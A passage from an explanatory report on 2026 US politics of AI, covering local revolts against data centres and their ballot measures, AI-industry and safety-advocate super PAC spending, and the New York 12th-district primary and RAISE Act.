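Many utilities also buy power in regional markets, where extra demand can raise prices for everyone, including people whose town has no data centre. This can happen even when the data centre company pays for its own connection. Some states are trying to make data centres pay for their own electricity supply, which could help with both problems if the companies add new power stations. But Data Center Watch notes that projects with their own power supplies tend to attract more opposition.

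### From local elections to moratorium proposals

Voters had already removed local officials for supporting data centres before 2025. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who supported a proposed Amazon data centre.

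The issue reached statewide elections in November 2025. Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after promising to protect households from higher power prices caused by data centres. Niquette and Cook thought the cost of electricity had helped the Democrats, but the results are weak evidence of this because both states lean Democratic and Trump was unpopular there. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices. That is somewhat better evidence, because Republicans usually win statewide elections there and the commission's main work is utility regulation. Even so, people can vote against high bills without blaming data centres.

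A Trump adviser told Niquette and Cook that Republican governors were more worried about a backlash against AI than the party's other leaders were. At that stage, the governors worried mostly about electricity bills and less about the threat to white-collar jobs.

Legislators then began to propose moratoriums, or temporary bans on new data centres. They usually present a moratorium as time to write rules on land, water and power, though opponents of data centres may hope it becomes permanent. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states during the first quarter of 2026. Most made little progress. MultiState reported that an Oklahoma proposal failed and that Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed another, after which more communities turned to local ballot measures.

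New York's legislature went further and passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres, Fortune (2026) reported in June. By late September, Governor Kathy Hochul had launched what her office called the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (the very largest) data centres. Data Center Watch (2026) also noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that local and state governments were increasingly restricting data centres before anyone had proposed a specific project. Cleveland's city council, for example, approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centres.

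Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted data centres, but on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

On June 24, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on data centres (Siegel (2026), *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A week later, the idea still had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo (2026), *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). On November 17, after the midterms, a group of leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres (News From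 The States (2026), *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). To become law, a moratorium would need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Trump was unlikely to sign one. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data centre for the jobs and taxes, though he admitted that the industry needed "a little public relations help". He then wrote on social media that the only reason for communities not to want data centres was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* on September 1. Many of the opponents lived in Republican areas. Abbott, by contrast, said data centres "got the backlash they deserve".

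### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch estimates the value of data centre projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its first report put the total at $64 billion over about two years to March 2025, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. The total for 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

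These figures show that opposition had grown, but not how much construction it prevented. A project counts as delayed if opponents disrupt its timetable while the developer is still seeking approval, and a blocked project may reappear nearby. Most of the $18 billion came from one $14 billion project in Arizona, which the company Tract withdrew in May 2024 after residents objected. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support.

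Delayed projects can also end up being abandoned. More than half of the $46 billion was for the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, whose two developers were still pursuing it when the first report came out. They gave up after a state appeals court upheld a ruling against the zoning changes they needed. The county had spent over $1.7 million defending the project in court, according to the University of Florida.

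The consultancy Exponent (2025) criticised the $64 billion figure because permits and changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Data Center Watch had itself warned against blaming opponents for every delay. But Exponent overstated its case when it said that several of the large blocked projects had faced no local opposition, since Data Center Watch's report describes objections from residents to all six. Data Center Watch also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its detailed reports.

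Relae, another tracker, found that community opposition led to the cancellation of 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, but this figure covers only cancellations, so it can't be compared directly with Data Center Watch's totals.

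The first Data Center Watch report also reviewed elected officials' public statements in districts where companies wanted to build data centres of more than 50 megawatts. In a much-quoted finding, 55% of the politicians who had come out against the projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. This shows that belonging to Trump's party did not stop local politicians from opposing an industry he supported. It does not show that Republicans were more hostile than Democrats, because most large projects were in Republican-leaning states, where there are more Republican officials to object. Republicans more often complained about tax breaks and Democrats about the environment, while both worried about the strain on the electricity grid.

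### The local votes of November 2026

Residents in some places bypassed their councils and took the issue to the ballot. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported a rule requiring public approval before the city could create large tax-incentive districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Campaigners in Ohio tried to amend the state constitution to ban all data centres above 25 megawatts, for which they needed about 413,000 valid signatures by July 1, according to Ohio State University.

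On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The others were in California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

"Limiting data centres" covered quite different things. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, gives Ballotpedia's breakdown:

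- Voters approved five complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter.
- They approved 12 partial bans in Kansas, Maine and Ohio. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and the Sunbury measure put a planned $2 billion Amazon project at risk.
- Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums.
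- Other places set zoning requirements or made large projects subject to a public vote. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for developments costing more than $450 million.
- Two Illinois measures only expressed opposition and had no legal force.

Some of the 40 results were votes against a proposal to allow data centres. Boulder City, Nevada, for example, refused to open part of the Eldorado Valley to them. (Trapnell lists outright bans in five Ohio towns, more than Ballotpedia's breakdown allows for, so Ballotpedia probably classed some of these as partial.)

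Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta planned a $1 billion data centre, was among the places that voted for a ban on data centres. Residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

News outlets gave different totals for these votes, mostly because they counted different things. EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) reported 41 questions in 38 jurisdictions, so some places voted on more than one. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Leaving it out gives 37 places in nine states, which matches reports of victories in "more than 30 localities in nine states". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, used Redbud Consulting's count of 45 measures. Redbud also drew on county election offices and local news, so it probably found a few measures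 that Ballotpedia had not. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, included votes from earlier in the year.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 measures, 40 against data centres | Local questions in ten states on November 3 | Greenwood |
| 38 jurisdictions | Places that voted on those 41 questions | EconoTimes |
| 37 jurisdictions in nine states | The same places without Harwood | Calculated from the rows above |
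| 45 measures, 44 against data centres | Redbud's list for November 3 | Rogelberg |
| 47 measures, 46 against data centres | All of 2026 up to November 13 | McCauley |

Four more measures were due in December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

The 40 wins do not come from a representative sample of American towns. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that 82% of the measures on Ballotpedia's list in September had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so the votes took place mostly where opponents were well organised. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and no vote took place. But data centres would probably have lost in many other towns too. Stanciuc reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community.

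### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood has about 940 residents and is ten miles from Fargo. In September 2025 its council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data centre that Applied Digital would build for Oracle to use. Residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the opposition. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital in July. The company told Rogelberg that it holds far more meetings with communities than the law requires.

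Swartz and his neighbours proposed an amendment to the town's charter. It would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings supported by evidence before the council could approve a large industrial project. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105.

The amendment could not have stopped the Applied Digital project, and it also covered other industries, so several headlines were misleading in describing this as a vote in favour of data centres. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the reviews would cost too much for such a small town. Supporters of the amendment said a campaign against it had played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Still, the industry can reasonably take some comfort from the result, because three-quarters of voters chose not to make the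 next data centre harder to build, even with one going up beside them.

### Opposition to AI or to an unwanted neighbour

Most of the local evidence suggests that residents object to having a data centre nearby more than to AI. They make the same complaints about proposed warehouses and factories, and the first Data Center Watch report cited a survey in which most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical about having one nearby. The ballot measures also did not distinguish AI from other computing, so a 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a data centre that stores photographs. OpenAI seems to favour this explanation too, since Rogelberg reports that AI companies were responding to the votes by rebranding their projects and offering communities more benefits.

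Opposition has also spread well beyond people who live near data centres. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, far more than the number of people who could live near it. Part of the reason is that a data centre can raise electricity prices across a whole region. That doesn't easily explain why someone in another state would sign the petition, but dislike of AI or the companies behind it might.

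Fear of losing jobs to AI does not seem to have been a major cause of the opposition. When people in Lordstown talked about jobs, their concern was that the data centre would create too few. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Greg Casar, the House Democrat who proposed a tax on AI companies to pay for jobs, called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", but he would benefit if that prediction came true.

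The connection to AI is clearest among national politicians. By late July, Pallone was saying that AI needed guardrails or data centre construction should halt (Siegel (2026), *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). He was using a popular demand to halt construction to get rules on AI. A moratorium would not directly make AI models safer, and a company refused permission in one town can try the next, as Tract did in Arizona. Statewide restrictions would be much harder to avoid. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that the states likely to restrict data centres held about 45% of planned US capacity.

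## The campaign groups: industry, safety advocates and Democratic populists

People who worry about AI models have to persuade legislators or help elect different ones, because they can't complain to a local council as opponents of a data centre can. AI safety advocates spent years paying for research and began spending heavily on elections only after the AI industry had.

### From research institutes to lobbying

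The first AI safety organisations were research institutes, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both opened in the 2000s, when politicians had little reason to think about advanced AI. A few philanthropists paid for most of this work. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen calls it "a major player" and discloses that it funds Justen's employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

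Tax law made it far easier to raise money for an institute that studied the risks of AI than for a group that lobbied Congress about them. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, such as a research institute, from their taxable income, but charities may not take part in election campaigns and can do only limited lobbying. Social-welfare nonprofits may lobby freely, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them, and most private foundations can give them little or nothing. Coefficient Giving had more legal freedom, but paying for fights with particular companies could have hurt its reputation.

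Lobbying groups multiplied after ChatGPT came out. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, set up the Action Fund that co-sponsored SB 1047. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, led Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied in Washington. The Center for AI Policy, which pressed Congress for binding rules on advanced AI, shut down in 2025 for lack of money.

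These groups were at a disadvantage against the companies. A large company can hire former congressional staff who already know the people it wants to persuade, while a small nonprofit has to ask for each meeting and then ask a legislator to take on a rich industry for little obvious reward. The sponsors of SB 1047 got their bill through both houses of the California legislature, but they had no large election fund to reward the legislators who voted for it or punish the governor for vetoing it.

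Leicht, who had predicted how the parties would divide over jobs, described the safety groups in Washington as a "handful" with a narrow range of tactical ideas. He expected newly rich employees of the AI companies to give them large sums. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), so many of their staff may soon have a lot of money to donate. Leicht worried that if it all went through a few prominent groups, it would arouse suspicion and provoke opponents to organise. The established groups also had a reason to keep newcomers out, since they would have to share the money with them.

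### What the industry copied from Fairshake

The industry's main election group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), such a group raises a huge fund, gives generously to friendly candidates in both parties, and spends heavily against a few candidates who want stricter rules. Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency. He lost his seat in 2024, and Fairshake claimed credit.

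Most of the friendly candidates were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which the group spreads fairly small sums over many safe races. It rewards politicians for their loyalty and makes the group look powerful. After the 2026 midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White's breakdown, which gives slightly different totals, shows where that figure comes from. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

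(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 91%

In the competitive races alone, the rate was 56%. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost. The 92% figure is therefore very weak evidence that the money changes results, although it may still frighten candidates who don't look into it.

The attacks are meant mostly to deter other politicians. A member of Congress who sees a critic of the industry lose after an expensive campaign is safest leaving the subject alone. This should work best on an issue few voters care about, because politicians can then give way to the industry without losing votes. Cryptocurrency was such an issue in 2024. AI was also a low priority for voters, but many more people had an opinion about it, usually a negative one.

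Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto method does not work for AI. Leading the Future's main target, the New York state legislator Alex Bores, gained support after the group attacked him, though he later lost his primary. But Leicht thought heavy industry spending had led some candidates to stop talking about AI, which is what the method is supposed to achieve. Both could be right, since an attack can draw attention to one critic and still persuade others to keep quiet.

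The threat also depends on the group's reputation. Fairshake's reputation suffered in 2026, when the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate and he won.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future appeared less than two months after the Senate voted down the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its main backers had wanted the ban. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported it. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said that with the wrong policies the United States could lose its lead in AI, and with it economic strength and national security.

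The money comes from very few people. Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that they and the firm had given the network $125 million by the election. The Brockmans say they give in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. That distinction matters legally, but it is unlikely to reassure a candidate much if they hear that OpenAI's president has paid for attack ads.

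Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* lists some smaller donors, including Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. The AI search company Perplexity is barred from giving to a super PAC because it is a government contractor, but a legally separate entity called Perplex AI gave $100,000.

Leading the Future is a super PAC that mostly passes money to other super PACs. By early November it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Having a separate group for each party lets the network present itself to each party's primary voters as one of their own. A third group, Build American AI, is a social-welfare nonprofit. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing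 regulation agenda* (2025), it was to run policy advertisements, particularly ones arguing for federal regulation in place of state laws.

The network supports both parties, but by the summer of 2026 it had attacked only Democrats. In July, a tracker of AI election money run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed $7.2 million spent supporting Democrats, $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Nearly all the attack money in the filings was spent against one candidate, Bores, so the figures don't prove that the network preferred Republicans, but they do show how much of its budget it was willing to use to make an example of him.

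Several of the Democrats Think Big supported were business-friendly incumbents, such as Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Sam Liccardo of California. But Sludge (2026) points out that the group also endorsed Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed rules for AI systems that affect housing, jobs and credit. This suggests that the group does not oppose every supporter of regulation. Clarke was also a sitting member of Congress, however, so the group may just as well have endorsed her because she was likely to win.

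The network became much more cautious in the general election. As of October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by Leading the Future and its main rival had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That is a plausible explanation for the change in the autumn. The Fairshake method would favour safe seats in any case, but the two networks had spent most of their primary money on races whose outcome was in doubt.

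### Public First

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Carson leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a social-welfare nonprofit that funds three super PACs. Carson runs Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Stewart runs Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan and passes nearly all its money to the other two.

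According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, Public First Action campaigns for safety standards, transparency, accountability and protection for whistleblowers. It also wants states to keep the right to pass stricter laws than Congress does. One of the first politicians it backed was Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws and was running for governor of Tennessee.

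Anthropic is Public First Action's largest known donor, having given $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the second gift that both were for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election. Reuters had wrongly reported in February that the company would spend the first gift on backing candidates who favoured regulation, an error that Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later explained.

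So other donors must have paid for the campaign advertisements. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who wanted regulation. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million had come from others. As a nonprofit, Public First Action does not have to name these donors, and it has chosen not to.

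The super PACs do have to name their direct donors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Earlier donors included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Cohen gave $500,000 and told Transformer that the industry's super PAC "motivated me in particular".

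Staff of the same companies therefore funded both sides. OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, while some OpenAI employees gave to its main opponent. In April, Anthropic also gave its employees a more conventional way to contribute by setting up AnthroPAC. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the PAC collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and, unlike a super PAC, can give money directly to candidates.

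Smaller groups also helped Public First's candidates. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded one called You Can Push Back. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street gave to another, Dream NYC, which supported Bores.

### The Democratic populists

Two more groups wanted Democrats to treat the AI industry as an opponent. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that had launched by mid-2026, drew support from AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together relied more on Democratic donors. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

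The populists and the safety advocates want some of the same laws, and campaign-finance trackers often count them together as "pro-safety", but they try to influence politicians differently. Public First helps candidates in both parties who support rules on AI, hoping that both parties will then feel responsible for the issue. The populists mostly punish politicians who help the industry or receive its help. Guardrails Alliance has said its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic".

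This strategy uses Fairshake's method against the industry. If voters begin to see AI money as a sign of corruption, a $500,000 advertising campaign from Leading the Future could lose a candidate more votes than it wins, and candidates might ask the industry to stay away. Guardrails Alliance therefore opposed two Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

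Tomorrow Together chose its targets more with the national election in mind. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reported $2.5 million of advertisements against Jon Husted in Ohio and Roger Marshall in Kansas. The group opposed them even though both had co-sponsored the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the mild bill to collect better data on AI and jobs. These advertisements and the group's $4 million campaign in House races would have been useful to Democrats even if AI had not been an issue. Every candidate the two groups opposed in the general election lost, but nearly all were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

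Some of Guardrails Alliance's own donors work in the AI industry, which is an obvious difficulty for the group. It can reasonably reply that an employee who pays for a campaign to restrain AI companies is different from an investor who pays to free them from regulation. But a slogan against "AI money" covers both, and an opponent could use it against any candidate Anthropic's staff support.

### One dollar from donor to advertisement

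Suppose Andreessen gives a dollar to Leading the Future.

1. Leading the Future reports his name to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), because it is a super PAC.
2. It transfers the dollar to Think Big, which reports that the money came from Leading the Future. A curious voter now has to look up a second committee to find Andreessen.
3. Think Big buys an advertisement and reports the purchase. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows, for example, that it spent $256,692 against Bores on March 16, 2026.
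4. The advertisement names Think Big as its sponsor. A viewer who has never heard of the group gets no hint that venture capitalists paid for it.

It can be hard to trace where the money ends up. According to Bot Mutiny, over $30 million of Leading the Future's money went through recently formed Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

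Money that anonymous donors give to Public First Action takes a similar route, but the nonprofit doesn't report their names. It passes the money to Jobs and Democracy, which reports only that the money came from Public First Action. On February 23, Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million to support Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The public can't see whose money paid for the advertisement, only which group bought it. Amodei's money is easier to trace because he gave to the super PAC.

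According to Koltai's figures, the anonymous part came to $24.3 million by the election, all of it given by Public First Action: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. Transformer called it ironic that a group whose main policy demand is transparency from AI companies should hide its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed all their donors, although Build American AI does not disclose its own. Cohen thought using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". It is, but that is a weak defence for a group that wants to hold AI companies to a higher standard than the law requires.

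The restriction on Anthropic's gifts should keep its own money out of elections, but the gifts can still help pay for campaign advertisements indirectly. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, Anthropic's gift could cover that and free the other $20 million for elections. A social-welfare nonprofit is also not allowed to make election work its main activity, so a large gift for education gives it more room to spend on campaigns. Anthropic must know that its gifts strengthen Public First Action in elections too.

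### Why many of the advertisements never mention AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both. Public First's two arms similarly praised or criticised Trump depending on which voters they were trying to reach.

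The simplest explanation for both groups' silence on AI is that it decides few votes. A group trying to win a Republican primary will talk about whatever moves Republican primary voters, and loyalty to Trump moves more of them than a position on state AI laws. Leading the Future had another reason to avoid the subject, because many voters disliked its message. But that cannot explain Public First's silence, because large majorities want more regulation of AI, as the group does.

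The groups don't need the public to know why they are spending, because the candidates know. Super PACs must report large purchases within a day or two, so candidates can see who is spending. A new member of Congress who won with $1 million of help from American Mission can work out what the donors would like, and that they might back a challenger in the next primary if they are disappointed.

This is enough for an industry group, which mostly wants Congress to override state laws and otherwise leave companies alone. It is less satisfactory for safety advocates, because a representative who won on border security has made no promise to voters about AI and may give way when the other side offers help too. Advertisements that don't mention AI also don't make voters care more about it. Tomorrow Together, by contrast, attacked Republicans over state AI laws because it wanted voters to connect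 the candidates with the industry.

The results are hard to interpret when the campaigns don't mention AI. If a candidate wins after a campaign about Trump, the victory is evidence about the effect of the spending, but not about what voters think of AI.

### What the groups spent

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million of independent expenditures, according to Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker. The safety advocates and populists, whose side had started in response to the industry's money, had together outspent the industry side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

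Other counts suggest that the industry figure is several million dollars too low. Citation Needed's July total for Leading the Future's network was $24.7 million. Adding the $7.4 million the network spent on the general election by late October gives about $32 million, although the two sums may overlap slightly. Gage also notes that press reports put the network's spending on one South Carolina Senate candidate at $4.8 million, while FEC records showed $3.2 million. Even at $32 million, the industry side would have spent less.

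The November totals come mostly from the quick reports that super PACs file during a campaign. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the database updates every six hours and replaces a figure when a committee amends its report. Fuller post-election reports were due on December 3, so the final totals may differ somewhat.

Much larger figures also circulate, because they count money the groups raised or moved between committees:

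| Amount | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups on both sides, by September | Campaign Legal Center |
| More than $140 million | What Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised by April | Axios |
| More than $80 million | What Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June | Axios |
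| About $52 million | All payments by Leading the Future, including transfers to its own arms | Koltai |
| $44.4 million | Independent expenditures by safety and populist super PACs to November 6 | Gage |
| $27.9 million | Independent expenditures by industry super PACs to November 6 | Gage |

Anyone who adds the $52 million to the $27.9 million will count many of the same dollars twice.

Public First Action and Public First PAC had sent about $27.6 million to the two party arms by the time of Koltai's report. If the arms spent all of it and had little other income, the populists and smaller safety groups would account for the remaining $17 million or so of the safety side's total. Late transfers and direct gifts could shift this split by several million dollars.

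PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) puts outside spending on House and Senate races at $4.0 billion through November 13, so the AI groups accounted for less than 2%. But they concentrated their money. Of the $50.7 million the two main networks spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went to the single House primary in which Bores was running, an amount few House candidates have ever had to plan for.

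### Whether Anthropic is buying rules that suit it

Critics accuse Anthropic of paying for regulation that would help its business. Regulation could favor a large company because it can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over more revenue than a small one can. A company that already does most of what a law requires would also have less to change than its rivals. Strict rules on releasing models could discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and some of which compete with Anthropic's products at a much lower price.

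The point about small companies is the weakest of the three, because laws on frontier AI mostly don't apply to small developers. The other two are more plausible. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and test results, and critics of SB 1047 had good reason to think it would lead some companies to release fewer open models.

Anthropic replies that AI companies have a responsibility to make the technology serve "the public good, not just their own interests", according to Reuters. When it announced its first gift, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In July it went further and argued that transparency rules were not enough because models were improving so fast.

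The history of the safety movement gives Anthropic some support, because the company joined an existing cause. Anthropic's donations began in 2026, but safety groups had demanded binding rules on frontier companies for years, and they sponsored SB 1047 when Anthropic was still asking for changes to it. Stricter rules would also bind Anthropic itself, so they would be a poor way to gain an advantage if the government used them to delay its best models.

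But Public First Action now depends heavily on Anthropic, a company it wants the government to regulate. If the group had raised $80 million by June and then received another $20 million from Anthropic, the company had provided up to 40% of its money. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the group may hesitate to support a rule that the company opposes. Most of the group's other donors remain secret, and some may be Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't easily check how independent it is.

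### Whether Leading the Future is buying freedom from rules

Demand Progress, a left-wing advocacy group, set up a website to track the industry network's spending. In *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future’s Efforts*, it accuses the network of spending tens of millions of dollars "to kill regulatory safeguards for AI". Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, complains more broadly that a tiny number of companies and investors, including Anthropic, are drowning out the public while Congress decides how to regulate them.

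Leading the Future replies that it wants one set of national rules rather than no rules. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry defends this position with its usual arguments about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China. Common Dreams reports that Leading the Future also says it supports sensible regulation to protect children and privacy.

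The backers' record makes this hard to accept in full. They supported the 2025 ban on state laws, which included no federal standard. Build American AI has since opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework of March 2026. That framework proposed some federal rules, but none as strict as the state laws on frontier models it would have overridden. The charge that the network wants "freedom from rules" is therefore fair for frontier models, but it overstates what the network asks for on other subjects.

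It is less certain whether the spending achieves anything. Campaign Legal Center argues that industries tend to get the policies they pay for, and cites the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries as precedents. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and Congress had not overridden state AI laws by the end of November. But a list of wins and losses doesn't include politicians who quietly drop a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign. The network finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and said it was already thinking about 2028.

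## The primary in New York's 12th district

By the summer of 2026, the industry's campaign groups and their opponents had fought over the same seat only once, in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers Manhattan from roughly 14th Street to 110th Street. The Democratic incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring after 34 years in Congress. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage in the district, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026), so the Democratic primary on June 23 would in practice choose his successor.

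### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. He used to be an engineer at the data company Palantir, and told Newsday (2026) that he quit during Trump's first term over the company's work on immigration enforcement. In 2025 he sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates frontier AI.

The bill initially resembled California's SB 1047. The first version, which the New York State Assembly printed in March 2025, required an annual outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill that June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated much larger changes. She signed the bill on December 19, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, and in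 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| | First version, March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
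| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Same | No ban, but developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
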